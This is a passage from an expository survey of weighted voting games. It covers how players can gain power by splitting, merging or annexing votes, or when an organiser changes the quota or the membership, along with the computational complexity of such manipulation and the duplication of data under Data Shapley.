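| Uniform | 36 | 73 | 100 |
| Poisson | 64 | 90 | 100 |

Splitting was much less successful under Shapley–Shubik than in the other experiment, even though the player picked the best split it had sampled. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the limits above suggest that splitting into more names carries larger risks. Under the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, the splitter's total index averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 times its original value and never reached 3.5 times that value. Under Deegan–Packel, the average was about 3 times and the maximum about 6 times.

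The Deegan–Packel index is so vulnerable because small names fit into many more of the coalitions it counts. In [20; 9, 9, 8, 2, 1], suppose the player with eight votes splits them among five names with 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes. The player's total Shapley–Shubik index falls slightly, from 0.183 to 0.177, and its normalised Banzhaf index falls by about half, from 0.182 to 0.092, but its Deegan–Packel index rises from 0.208 to 0.361.

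Lasisi also simulated mergers and annexations, and found all three indices highly susceptible to annexing but much less so to merging. This is expected in theory, because the annexer in these comparisons pays nothing for the votes. Merging was less often profitable when the quota was a large share of the total weight, which fits the rule that nobody gains by merging when every player is indispensable.

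### Power compared with votes

A player's index may be far out of line with its votes even before a split, so Gafni and colleagues compared the index after a split with the player's share of the votes rather than with its earlier index. In their model, small players have one vote each and cannot split, while large players have two or more and can divide them as they like. Several large players may split at the same time.

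The large players' joint Shapley–Shubik index has been proved never to exceed twice their joint share of the votes. If they hold 30 per cent of the votes, they have at most 60 per cent of the power, and the small players have at least 40 per cent. Splitting does not change how many votes each side has, so the limit still applies after any combination of splits.

Suppose the small players have m votes in total and the large players have a. The proof shows that the small players' joint index is at least (m − a)/(m + a), which leaves the large players at most 2a/(m + a), twice their share of the votes. If the quota is one vote, the first player to arrive is pivotal, and the inequality is easy to check. If the quota is higher, either the first player to arrive is a large one who meets it alone, or the remaining players play a smaller game with a lower quota, to which the inequality already applies.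 Averaging over all possible first arrivals gives the inequality for the original game.

A large player can come very close to the limit. If one player has 10 votes, nine others have one each and the quota is 10, the large player decides everything with 10/19 of the votes, so its power is 1.9 times its share. There is no corresponding lower limit. If a player has 100 votes, 100 others have one each and a decision needs all 200 votes, the large player has half the votes but an index of 1/101.

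In a body with only one large player, that player can always split into single votes. All the names in the game are then identical, so the player's total index equals its share of the votes. By the factor-of-two limit, this is at least half of what the best split could give it, and the player needs no calculations to achieve it. In the 200-vote body, splitting this way raises the player's index from 1/101 to 1/2.

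Splitting completely into single votes can reduce a player's index when there are other large players. In [6; 5, 5], it reduces the index from 1/2 to 1/6. But refusing to split can also reduce a player's index. Suppose three players have ten votes each, ten others have one each, and a decision needs all 40 votes. Each player starts with an index of 1/13. If two of the large players split into single votes, the third one's index falls to 1/31. If it then splits as well, its combined index rises to 1/4. Aziz and colleagues note that in such games every player has the same reason to split. Once everybody has split, the organisation divides the money in proportion to votes.

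The limit on joint power does not apply to individual players. In [100; 97, 2, 1] all three players are indispensable, so the one with 2 per cent of the votes has an index of 1/3. Gafni and colleagues found a looser limit for a single player, showing that its index cannot exceed its number of votes divided by the number of players. If the other players stay in a fixed order, each place the player can take has a different number of votes ahead of it, and a player with w votes is pivotal for at most w of those numbers. The limit falls whenever any player adds a name. A player with three votes in a body of ten players can have an index of at most 0.3, and if it splits into three names, their combined index is at most 0.25.

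The normalised Banzhaf index has no limit of this kind. Gafni and colleagues consider a player with 3,200 votes among 64,000 single voters, with a quota of 33,600, half of the total. If the single voters decide by tossing coins, about 32,000 of them vote yes, almost always to within a few hundred. The large player is pivotal whenever between 30,400 and 33,599 single voters vote yes, which is practically always, so its normalised Banzhaf index is almost 1, although it has less than 5 per cent of the votes. Its Shapley–Shubik index is only 0.05, because every possible number of single voters ahead of it is equally likely under that index. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, 3,200 single voters in such a body could therefore merge and raise their joint share from under 5 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

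For the Deegan–Packel index, Gafni and colleagues proved that large players' joint power is at most three times their share of the votes, and the worst case they found is close to twice. The same property that lets players gain by splitting into small names can make them lose by splitting into large ones. If one player has 16 votes, 16 others have one each and the quota is 17, the large player's index is 1/2. Splitting into two names with eight votes each creates thousands of coalitions with one large name and nine single voters, and the large player's combined index falls to 0.10.

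How much large players can jointly lose by splitting remains uncertain. Gafni and colleagues conjecture that no combination of splits can make them lose more than half of their joint power on the Shapley–Shubik index. By the factor-of-two theorem, this holds when all of them split into single votes. The dictator with 200 votes who kept 0.505 after splitting in half was just above the conjectured limit.

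They tested the conjecture by computer on all 5,833,920 games in which the small players and the large players each have fewer than 25 votes in total, making about 1.25 billion comparisons between a game and a possible result of splitting. In the worst case, the large players' joint power before the split was 1.958 times their power afterwards. This happens when a dictator with 24 votes among 23 single voters splits completely, and its power falls from 1 to 24/47. The largest gain from splitting was a factor of 12.5, and in most cases the ratio was close to 1.

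Gafni and colleagues could not prove the conjecture even in the special case where the small players together cannot reach the quota but the large players together can. As a single bloc, the large players would then have all the power, so the conjecture implies that the pivotal player in a random order is a large one at least half of the time. No proof or counterexample appears to have been published since.

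Real parties cannot always split into single votes. Gafni and colleagues mention the Israeli parliament, where a party must win enough votes for about three seats to enter, so a party with five seats could not safely split. They therefore also ran the factor-of-two test on small games with a minimum player size, which they set at values from 2 to 11 votes. The large players' power never exceeded 1.89 times their share of the votes.

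## Whether computational difficulty prevents manipulation, 2005 to 2026

In random voting games most splits lower the splitter's power, so a player who wants to gain has to find one that raises it. If no computer could find such a split in a reasonable time, an organisation could pay by a power index without worrying about false names. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested this kind of protection for elections in 1989. Bachrach and Elkind, and also Aziz and colleagues, applied the idea to weighted voting games and proved that profitable splits are hard to find in general. But their proofs concern the hardest cases, and profitable splits are usually much easier to find in real voting bodies.

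"Hard" has a technical meaning here, which depends on three terms:

- A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can quickly check.
- #P is the class of counting problems that ask how many solutions a problem in NP has.
- PP is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a count decides, for example whether at least half of all candidates are solutions.

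Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the length of a weight is its number of digits. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Prasad and Kelly showed in 1990 that calculating a player's raw Banzhaf index is #P-complete, and Deng and Papadimitriou showed the same for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1994. These results alone don't rule out manipulation, because a player may know that splitting its votes helps without knowing any index. If a proposal needs every vote to pass, for example, any split increases the player's total Shapley–Shubik index. The difficulty of finding a beneficial split therefore had to be proved separately.

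### A voting game that hides a number puzzle

The proofs start from Partition, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers divides into two groups with equal sums. They turn the list into a voting game in which one player gains by splitting if and only if the list divides. Anyone who could quickly recognise profitable splits could therefore quickly solve Partition.

Aziz and colleagues' version for the normalised Banzhaf index takes numbers a₁, ..., aₖ with sum X and creates one player with weight 8aᵢ for each number. The manipulator has two votes and the quota is 4X + 2. The other players have 8X votes in total, and every coalition of them weighs a multiple of 8, so its weight either equals 4X or differs from 4X by at least 4. The manipulator's two votes matter only to a coalition that weighs exactly 4X, and one exists only if the numbers can be split into two groups with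 equal sums.

The lists 3, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5 both add up to 10, so both give a quota of 42. The first list gives the game [42; 32, 24, 24, 2], where the manipulator has 2 votes. Coalitions of the three large players have 0, 24, 32, 48, 56 or 80 votes, so two more never change the result. The manipulator is therefore a dummy, and so are both of its names if it splits. The second list gives [42; 40, 24, 16, 2]. The largest player alone has 40 votes, as do the other two large players together, so the manipulator is pivotal for both coalitions.

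The proof also needs the split to raise the manipulator's index when the list divides, but the published calculation mistakenly omits the cases in which a large player joins a coalition that already weighs exactly 4X. When these cases are included, splitting into two single votes doubles every player's count and leaves the index unchanged. In the example, the manipulator has 2 of the 12 pivotal positions before the split and 4 of 24 afterwards.

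The theorem still holds when the game has one more player, with a single vote, and a quota of 4X + 3. Aziz and colleagues use this game for the Shapley–Shubik index. In [43; 40, 24, 16, 2, 1], the manipulator has 2 of 24 pivotal positions. Splitting gives it 4 of 46, which raises its index from 0.083 to 0.087. The large players' counts double as before, but the extra player's count stays at 2, so the total less than doubles. If the list can't be divided into two equal sums, the small players have only three votes between them and remain dummies.

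The manipulator in this game has only one possible split, into two single votes, so the difficulty lies in knowing whether that split helps. The result also holds in the skills model of 2005 if each large player has one skill with the corresponding weight and the manipulator has two skills with a weight of 1 each.

### From NP-hard to PP-complete

Bachrach and Elkind proved in 2008 that it is NP-hard to tell whether a player can gain by splitting under the Shapley–Shubik index. In 2009, Aziz and colleagues proved the same for splitting and annexing under the normalised Banzhaf index, and for merging under both indices. These problems are therefore at least as hard as any in NP, and they could be harder, because there may be no quick way to prove that a given split is profitable.

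In 2009, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra showed that deciding whether two players gain by merging under the Shapley–Shubik index is in PP (probabilistic polynomial time), and conjectured that it is PP-complete. Rey and Rothe proved the conjecture in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2014) and extended the result to larger mergers and to the raw Banzhaf index.

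Their construction for the raw Banzhaf index shows why counting matters. Take a list of n numbers with an even sum α, and give one player twice each number in votes. Add four players with one vote each and set the quota at α. Suppose that three of the single-vote players consider merging. Their combined index changes by

$$\frac{A-B}{2^{\,n+3}}$$

where A is the number of groups in the list that add up to α/2 − 2, and B is the number that add up to α/2 − 1. With the list 2, 2, 4, two groups add up to 2 and none adds up to 3, so the three players' total rises from 6/64 to 8/64. In general they gain if A is greater than B, and finding a single group of either kind doesn't settle that. Someone has to compare two counts, which is a typical PP question.

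The table gives the best results for each index. A split is "given" if the player has already chosen the weights of its new names.

| Question | Shapley–Shubik | Raw Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a given merger pay? | PP-complete, even for two players | Never for two players, PP-complete for three | NP-hard |
| Does a given split pay? | PP-complete | Never for two names, PP-complete for three | NP-hard |
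| Does any split into a stated number of names pay? | PP-hard | Never for two names, PP-hard for three | NP-hard |
| Does annexing a given player pay? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard |

Annexing is easier to analyse because, on the first two indices, it never lowers the annexer's power. It raises that power unless the annexed player is a dummy, meaning a player who is never pivotal. An annexer who gets the votes for free doesn't need to check this, because annexing carries no risk. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, annexing can lower the annexer's power, so calculating its effect matters.

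Two gaps remained in 2014. Rey and Rothe's method fails for the normalised Banzhaf index because each game has its own total to divide by, so comparing two counts is no longer enough. For the other two indices, the gap concerns splits whose weights the player still has to choose. Rey and Rothe showed that this problem is PP-hard and that, if the number of names is small enough to list them, it belongs to the larger class NP^PP. This class contains problems for which a computer that can answer PP questions can quickly check a proposed solution. They conjectured that the problem is complete for NP^PP for the raw Banzhaf index.

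Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025) still listed this gap as open in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*. They had already proved completeness for several problems in which an organiser adds or removes players, and hoped the method would also work for splitting.

### Small weights

Partition is hard only when the numbers are large. If they are small, a computer can work through the possible totals one by one. It can calculate power indices the same way, by keeping a table of how many coalitions have each total weight and updating it one player at a time.

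Suppose a player with three votes in [9; 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], one of the games from the previous section, wants to know its raw Banzhaf index. The table below counts the coalitions of the other five players by total votes. To include a player with w votes, the computer adds to each entry the old value of the entry w places to its left.

| Players included so far | 0 votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
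|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with one vote | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the one with two | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the other one with three | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The player is pivotal if the others have 6, 7 or 8 votes, which happens in 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 of the 32 coalitions. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the computer keeps a separate row of counts for each coalition size.

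A parliament is a small problem by this measure. Suppose it has 150 seats and a quota of 76, and a party with 24 seats faces 14 others. The others can form only 16,384 coalitions, so a computer could list them all. The table is smaller, with 15 possible coalition sizes and 76 possible totals, or 1,140 entries. The computer updates it 14 times, which takes at most 15,960 additions.

The party can divide its 24 seats between two names in 12 ways. Calculating the Shapley–Shubik index of both names in each case takes about 440,000 additions. There are 1,574 ways to divide the seats among any number of names, and testing all of them takes at most about 4 billion additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Such a party can find its best split exactly, so the hardness theorems don't protect its rivals.

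The method is slow when weights are large. If the weights are sums of money in cents and the quota is 10 million euros, the table needs a billion columns. The number of possible splits also grows quickly with the number of names. Aziz and colleagues showed that the method is fast for small weights if the number of names is capped, but left open whether a fast method exists without a cap.

### Sampling

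A player with large weights can estimate its index by drawing random orders of the players and counting how often it is pivotal. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this technique in 1960 to study the American electoral college. Aziz and colleagues used a later version by Bachrach and others, with a known margin of error. To estimate an index to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

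$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random orders. The number doesn't depend on how many players there are or how large their weights are. An estimate within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 18,400 orders. The simulations described in the previous section used a margin of 0.001 and a failure probability of 0.00001, which takes about 6.1 million.

To find a profitable split, the player estimates its current index and the indices its two names would have after each possible split. It accepts a split only if the estimated gain is more than 3ε, because each of the three estimates could be wrong by ε. If all the estimates are within this margin, every split it accepts is profitable, and it finds every split that gains more than 6ε. With a margin of 0.001 and a fund of 1,000,000, it finds every split that would bring in more than 6,000. A player who tests many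 splits needs a smaller δ to keep the overall risk of error low, but this requires few extra orders because their number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

The hardness results give little protection against manipulation under the Shapley–Shubik index, because sampling random orders of the players can detect any power that isn't tiny. A player with an index of 1 per cent is pivotal in about one random order in a hundred, so a few hundred orders will almost certainly reveal that it has power. Suppose that the list in the Partition game has 100 numbers and divides into equal halves in only one way, with 50 numbers on each side. The manipulator's index is then about 10⁻³¹. This power is hard to detect, but nobody would profit from detecting it, since splitting in two would less than double the index.

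Rey and Rothe suggest that PP-hardness may protect better than NP-hardness, because fewer of the usual ways around NP-hardness work for larger classes. Kaczmarek and Rothe agree that NP-hardness gives no protection in practice, since modern solvers handle many NP-hard problems well. They expect problems that are hard for NP^PP to be too hard for these solvers. But a manipulator doesn't need an exact solution. In Rey and Rothe's merger game, the gain is proportional to the difference between two counts, so sampling fails to decide only cases where the players have almost nothing to gain or lose.

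The normalised Banzhaf index is harder to estimate, because the player has to estimate everyone's raw index and then divide their own by the total. If the quota is very high, random coalitions rarely come near it, so a sample may contain no pivotal player, even though the normalised indices still add up to 1.

### Splits that need little or no calculation

Some players can recognise a good split from the weights alone. Aziz and colleagues describe a small player among large ones whose weights are all multiples of the same number. In [43; 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 4], any four of the large players have 40 votes and need three more. The small player is pivotal only when it joins directly after exactly four of them, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/6. If it splits its votes equally between two names, four large players need both names to win. The combined index rises to 5/21, or 0.238, a gain of 43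 per cent.

Other players can use trial and error, which nearly always worked in the random games of the previous section. Aziz and colleagues concluded that profitable splits are easy to find in practice, despite their own hardness theorems. In Lasisi and Allan's simulations, players often gained after testing only a tenth of the possible splits.

### The organiser has to calculate too

An organisation that pays by a power index has to calculate the indices, which is also hard when weights are large. Aziz and colleagues themselves object that the defence seems to assume weights small enough for the organiser's calculations but too large for the manipulator's. They reply that the organiser may have more computing power than any individual player, and that players may want more voting power even if they can't calculate it.

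Computational difficulty is a weak defence against manipulation if the manipulator needs only slightly more computation than the organiser. To test one split, a player calculates its own index before the split and the indices of the resulting names afterwards, while the organiser calculates an index for every player. In a body with 15 members, testing a split in two therefore takes about a fifth as much work as calculating every player's share without splitting. If the organiser estimates the shares by sampling, the player can use the same method. Wanting voting power gives players little reason to split, because two names that always vote together have the same influence as one.

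It is still unknown how many splits a player needs to test. A player with a million votes can divide them between two names in 500,000 ways, and the gap between the PP-hardness lower bound and the NP^PP upper bound concerns this search. Aziz and colleagues ask whether a player who can gain will always find a profitable split after testing a number of splits that grows only with the logarithm of its weight. For a million votes, that might be a few dozen.

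All these methods require the player to know the quota and the other players' weights. A player that has to register its names before the others declare their weights can't test any split. Judging by the random games, a player splitting blindly would lose more often than gain. Keeping the weights secret until registration closes may therefore deter more splitting than computational difficulty does, except where the quota is known to be so high that every vote is needed.

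## Changing the quota or the membership, 2008 to 2026

An organiser that keeps the weights secret until registration closes makes splitting risky for players, but the organiser knows every weight. It often also decides how many votes a proposal needs and who may join. By changing either, it can shift power, and any money allocated according to power, from one member to another without anyone using a false name.

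### One body under six quotas

Suppose A, B and C have 3, 2 and 1 votes. The table gives their indices at every possible quota.

| Quota | Smallest winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik (A, B, C) | Raw Banzhaf (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B or C alone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | A or B alone | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | A alone, or B with C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
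| 4 | A with B, or A with C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 5 | A with B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 6 | All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

C has no power at a quota of 5 and a third of the power at a quota of 6. If the three divide a fund of 1,000,000 by the Shapley–Shubik index, raising the quota from 4 to 5 moves about 167,000 from each of A and C to B.

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half. With a total weight of W, the quotas q and W − q + 1 give the same indices, because a player who is pivotal in one order of arrival at the first quota is pivotal in the reverse order at the second. Results about very low quotas, which no real body uses, therefore also apply to very high ones.

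### How far a quota can move a player

*Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* (Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2008) shows that in a body of n players, the heaviest player's Shapley–Shubik index is always between 1/n and 1, and that changing the quota can move it from one extreme to the other. For example, if one player has n votes and the rest have one each, all players have equal power at a quota of 1, and the heaviest player decides everything at a quota of n.

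Any other player can drop to zero in some bodies, and how much it can lose depends on its rank. The jth heaviest player never has more than 1/j, since at least j − 1 others have at least as much, and in some bodies it has exactly 1/j. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the two-vote player has 1/3 at a quota of 2 and nothing at a quota of 4. The limits on the raw Banzhaf index are looser for light players, and the tenth heaviest can have up to about 0.25.

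It is easy to check whether any quota would strip a particular player of power. Such a quota exists if and only if some heavier player has more votes than all the players lighter than itself combined. In the table, no quota does this to B, because A's three votes only equal B's and C's together.

A parliament with parties of 45, 35, 15 and 5 seats fails the test. The 35-seat party outweighs the two small ones together, so both are powerless at a quota of 35 and at its mirror image, 66. They are also powerless at 67, the usual two-thirds majority. At a simple majority of 51, the parties have Shapley–Shubik indices of 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. At 67, the two large parties have 1/2 each, so the 35-seat party has doubled its power and the small parties have lost their combined 1/3.

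An organiser can also give all players equal power by setting the quota equal to the smallest weight, so that any player can win alone. Giving players with different weights different power is sometimes impossible. Zuckerman and colleagues proved that if there are at least three players and each outweighs all the lighter ones combined, two of the three lightest have equal power whatever the quota.

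### Choosing the best quota

Zuckerman and colleagues left open how to find the quota that helps a chosen player most. In *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, Zick, Skopalik and Elkind (2011) found that setting the quota equal to the player's own weight, w, maximizes the player's Shapley–Shubik index.

When the quota equals a player's weight w, the player is pivotal whenever the players ahead of it have fewer than w votes in total. At a higher quota q, it is pivotal when they have at least q − w but fewer than q. Any order in which the player is pivotal at q can be turned into one in which it is pivotal at w by moving the shortest run of players from the front with at least q − w votes to just behind the player. Those still ahead then have fewer than w votes. The move is reversible, so different orders lead to different new orders, and the player is pivotal in at least as many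 orders at w as at q. In the table, each player reaches its maximum when the quota equals its weight.

Minimising a player's power is harder, and Zick and colleagues had no fast method that always works. They suggested trying only two quotas, 1 and w + 1. In simulations with 30 players and weights drawn from a Poisson distribution, one of these was the worst quota for the player in all 100 games. The worst quota was usually w + 1 for the lightest 70 to 80 per cent of players and 1 for the rest. With evenly spread weights, the two quotas missed the minimum more often, but the player's power at the better of the two was still close to it.

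An organiser may have only two quotas to choose from. Deciding which gives a player more power is PP-complete for both the Shapley–Shubik and the raw Banzhaf index, and Zuckerman and colleagues proved that this holds even if the quotas differ by a single vote. Zick and colleagues showed that telling whether the current quota is already the best for a player is coNP-hard, which is as strong a barrier as NP-hardness. An organiser can thus know the best quota without knowing whether changing to it would increase the player's power.

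As with splitting, this gives members little protection when weights are small, and Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that complexity alone is not an adequate defence. The journal version, *Manipulating the quota in weighted voting games* (2012), also reports experiments in which small changes to the quota significantly affected a player's power.

### Admitting and expelling members

Rey and Rothe formulated changes of membership as computational problems. In one version, an organiser can add at most k players to a voting game from a pool of outsiders with known weights. The problem is to decide whether some choice of new players would raise a particular player's power index. The goal may instead be to lower the index, keep it the same, avoid raising it, or avoid lowering it. In the other version, the organiser expels up to k members.

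As a political example of these goals, Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024), in *Control by Adding Players*, imagine Poland insisting that Germany's power must not increase when Ukraine joins the European Union.

Which players the organiser expels can matter more than how many. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) gives the example [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1], where each two-vote player has a raw Banzhaf index of 1/4. Expelling a three-vote player lowers this to 3/16, while expelling a two-vote player leaves it at 1/4 for the other two.

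In both versions, the quota stays the same when the membership changes, so after many admissions two opposing groups might both be able to win, and after many expulsions it might be impossible for any group to win. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2023), in *Controlling weighted voting games by deleting or adding players*, therefore also studied a quota that stays a fixed share of the total weight, as the Council of Ministers' quota roughly did when the Council enlarged. In [6; 3, 3, 2], the two-vote player is a dummy. If a player with one vote joins and the quota stays at 6, the two-vote player's Shapley–Shubik index rises to 1/6. If the quota instead stays at three quarters of the votes, it becomes 6.75, effectively 7, and the two-vote player's index rises to only 1/12.

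Membership changes can shift power more when the quota moves with the total vote. In [4; 5, 1, 1], the first player is a dictator. If a player with ten votes joins and the quota stays at 4, either of the two heavy players can win alone, so the first player still has an index of 1/2. If the quota stays at four sevenths of the total, it rises to 10, and the newcomer becomes the dictator. Admissions can never turn a dummy into a dictator, but expulsions can when the quota moves, because a dummy who is the only member left decides everything.

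Solving these problems means searching through possible changes and comparing two indices for each one. The comparison is a PP question, so the problems belong to NP^PP, like the search for a profitable split. In 2024, Kaczmarek and Rothe proved that admitting players is NP^PP-complete for all five goals, on both the Shapley–Shubik and the raw Banzhaf index. In 2025, they proved the same for expelling players to lower a player's raw Banzhaf index, to keep it unchanged or to prevent it from rising. Whether expelling players is NP^PP-complete remained open for the other two goals on that index and for all five on the Shapley–Shubik index. For changing the quota, they had shown only weaker lower bounds.

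The hard cases have long lists of candidates and weights with very many digits. A council that may admit up to three of ten applicants has 175 possible choices and can calculate the effect of each. An organisation that admits ten of a hundred applicants has about 17 trillion, so it probably couldn't be sure of finding the best one, although it might easily find a good one.

### Quotas that bring power close to votes

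An organiser can also use the quota to protect members. If every player's index equalled its share of the votes, whatever names the players used, splitting or merging would not change the players' combined payoff, as under proportional division. If every index is only within ε of the player's share, both before and after a player splits into k names, the splitter gains at most (k + 1)ε. With two names and an ε of 0.001, that is at most 3,000 from a fund of 1,000,000.

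The best-known quota of this kind comes from a debate about fairness between countries. Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so a country's power in an international council should be proportional to that square root. His rule sets the power each country should have but not the weights that produce it. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed making the weights proportional to the square roots and choosing the quota at which power matches weight. For the 25 members the Union then had, this quota was 62 per cent.

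In *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006) found that a quota of 61.4 per cent best matches voting power to voting weight in a union of 27 members. At that quota, Germany has 9.55 per cent of the weight and 9.54 per cent of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index, Poland has 6.49 and 6.50, and Malta has 0.66 of each. They found similar quotas for randomly generated unions, averaging 66 per cent for ten members and 61.4 per cent for 26.

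A normal approximation explains why such a quota exists. If every member tosses a coin, the total weight of the yes votes roughly follows a bell curve around one half. A member is pivotal if the others' total falls within a window as wide as the member's weight. Where the curve bends, a wide window catches more or less than its proportional share, but one standard deviation above the middle the curve is almost straight. A quota at that point makes the chance of being pivotal nearly proportional to weight. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, it is

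$$q^*\approx\frac12\Bigl(1+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\Bigr).$$

For the weights of the 27 countries, this gives a quota of 61.6 per cent, close to the computed value. With M members of similar size, the quota is about ½(1 + 1/√M). Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, derived this formula exactly for bodies in which one member has two or three times the weight of each of the others.

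The quota makes proposals harder to pass. In a large body of this kind, about 16 per cent would pass if members voted at random, compared with about half under simple majority. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) considers rules that also require the support of a minimum number of countries, which can make passing a proposal much harder still. In one variant, the best vote quota rises to about 78 per cent, and proposals would hardly ever pass.

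### Where the match fails

These quotas fit the body as reported, but may no longer fit after a merger. In [4; 2, 1, 1, 1], each member's normalised Banzhaf index equals its share of the votes, which is 2/5 for the largest and 1/5 for each of the others. If two single-vote members merge, the game becomes [4; 2, 2, 1]. The remaining single-vote member becomes a dummy, and the merged pair's combined index rises from 2/5 to 1/2.

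Under any majority quota, if a bloc has enough votes to meet the quota alone, merging gives it all the power, which can be almost twice its share of the votes.

The right quota also depends on the index. Suppose one member has two votes and the other M − 1 have one each. Under Shapley–Shubik, for any quota from 2 to M, the larger member is pivotal in two of the M positions in which it can join. Its index is therefore 2/M at all of these quotas, slightly more than its 2/(M + 1) share of the votes.

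Voting power is usually closer to proportional to voting weight in larger bodies. Penrose believed that under simple majority the ratio of two voters' power approaches the ratio of their weights as the body grows, and Lindner and Machover proved some special cases in 2004. But there are exceptions at every size. If 26 members have two votes each, one member has one vote and the quota is 27 of the 53 votes, any 14 members can win and no 13 can. The one-vote member therefore has as much power as each of the others, 3.7 per cent of the total, with 1.9 per cent of the votes. Adding more pairs of two-vote members preserves this equality. Słomczyński and Życzkowski report that Lindner called such cases "atypical, contrived exceptions".

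Researchers have tested how closely power follows weight when the weights are drawn at random. Gafni and colleagues summarise the main results. Jelnov and Tauman (2014) assumed that every division of the total weight among the players is equally likely, and found that the expected ratio of a player's Shapley–Shubik index to its share of the weight quickly approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Oren, Bachrach and co-authors studied other random models in papers from 2014 and 2016, and showed that with a quota of about half the total weight, power equals the share of weight with high probability.

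Zick and colleagues found much the same in simulations with 30 players, where most players' indices stayed very close to their vote shares over a wide range of quotas around one half. In one game with 20 players, a player with 5.2 per cent of the votes had almost exactly that share of the power at any quota between roughly 25 and 75 per cent. In another, where all the weights were between 23 and 36, the index of the second heaviest player fluctuated strongly with the quota. Small changes in the quota affected very heavy players the most.

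These results are reassuring for an organiser whose members did not choose their weights with the index in mind, but less so if members can choose how to divide or combine their votes, because a manipulator can look for the exceptions that random weights rarely produce. Gafni and colleagues object that the models' assumptions, such as independent weights, may not hold in practice, and they give examples with quotas very close to one half in which power is far from proportional.

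Small bodies may have no suitable quota at all. With members of 45, 35 and 20 votes, the only possible results at quotas above half are these:

| Quota | Shapley–Shubik indices | Shares of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 55 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| 56 to 65 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| 66 to 80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| 81 to 100 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |

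An organisation that divides a fund by formula has little use for a proportional quota, because it can pay members in proportion to their votes and so protect exactly against splitting and merging. The quota matters more where members bargain over their shares, as parties do over ministries or budgets. A quota that keeps power close to votes may weaken the motive to split or merge there. But parliaments often cannot choose their quota freely, since a constitution may prescribe a simple majority for ordinary laws and two thirds for important ones. In the parliament with parties of 45, 35, 15 and 5 seats, the two-thirds rule leaves the two smallest parties, which hold a fifth of the seats, without any power.

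## Copied and divided data sets, 2019 to 2026

Duplicate data are harder to police than duplicate votes, which an organisation can catch by counting ballots. An owner can copy a data set at no cost and offer it for sale under several names. This became a practical concern when computer scientists proposed using the Shapley value to pay people whose data train machine-learning models, programs that learn from examples to make predictions.

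Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou named this approach Data Shapley in 2019. The players are data providers or individual data points. The worth of a coalition is the accuracy of a model trained only on that coalition's data, usually minus the accuracy of an untrained model. Suppose an untrained model is right 50 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 70 per cent with A's data, 60 per cent with B's and 75 per cent with both. A adds 20 points if it arrives first and 15 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. B's is 7.5, and the two values add up to the full 25-point improvement.

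### What a copy earns

Suppose two owners hold the same data, and any group with at least one copy has a worth of 1. The first owner to join adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one owner enters a second copy under another name, there are three identical players with a value of 1/3 each, and the copier collects 2/3.

When players hold identical data sets and any one set yields the full value of 1, each player's raw Banzhaf value is the weight on joining an empty coalition. That weight halves with each added player. Two such players receive 1/2 each. If one of them adds a copy under a new name, each of the three receives 1/4, so the copier's total is still 1/2. A second copy lowers it to 3/8.

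| Extra copies | Copier, Shapley | Rival, Shapley | Copier, raw Banzhaf | Rival, raw Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Under the raw Banzhaf value, the copier gains nothing, but the rival's payment halves with each copy. An owner could therefore drive a competitor out of the market with one copy, at no cost to itself. The total payment also falls, from 1 to 3/4 after one copy. If the buyer had promised the full amount and scaled the payments up to match, the copier would again receive 2/3.

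### Copying when returns diminish

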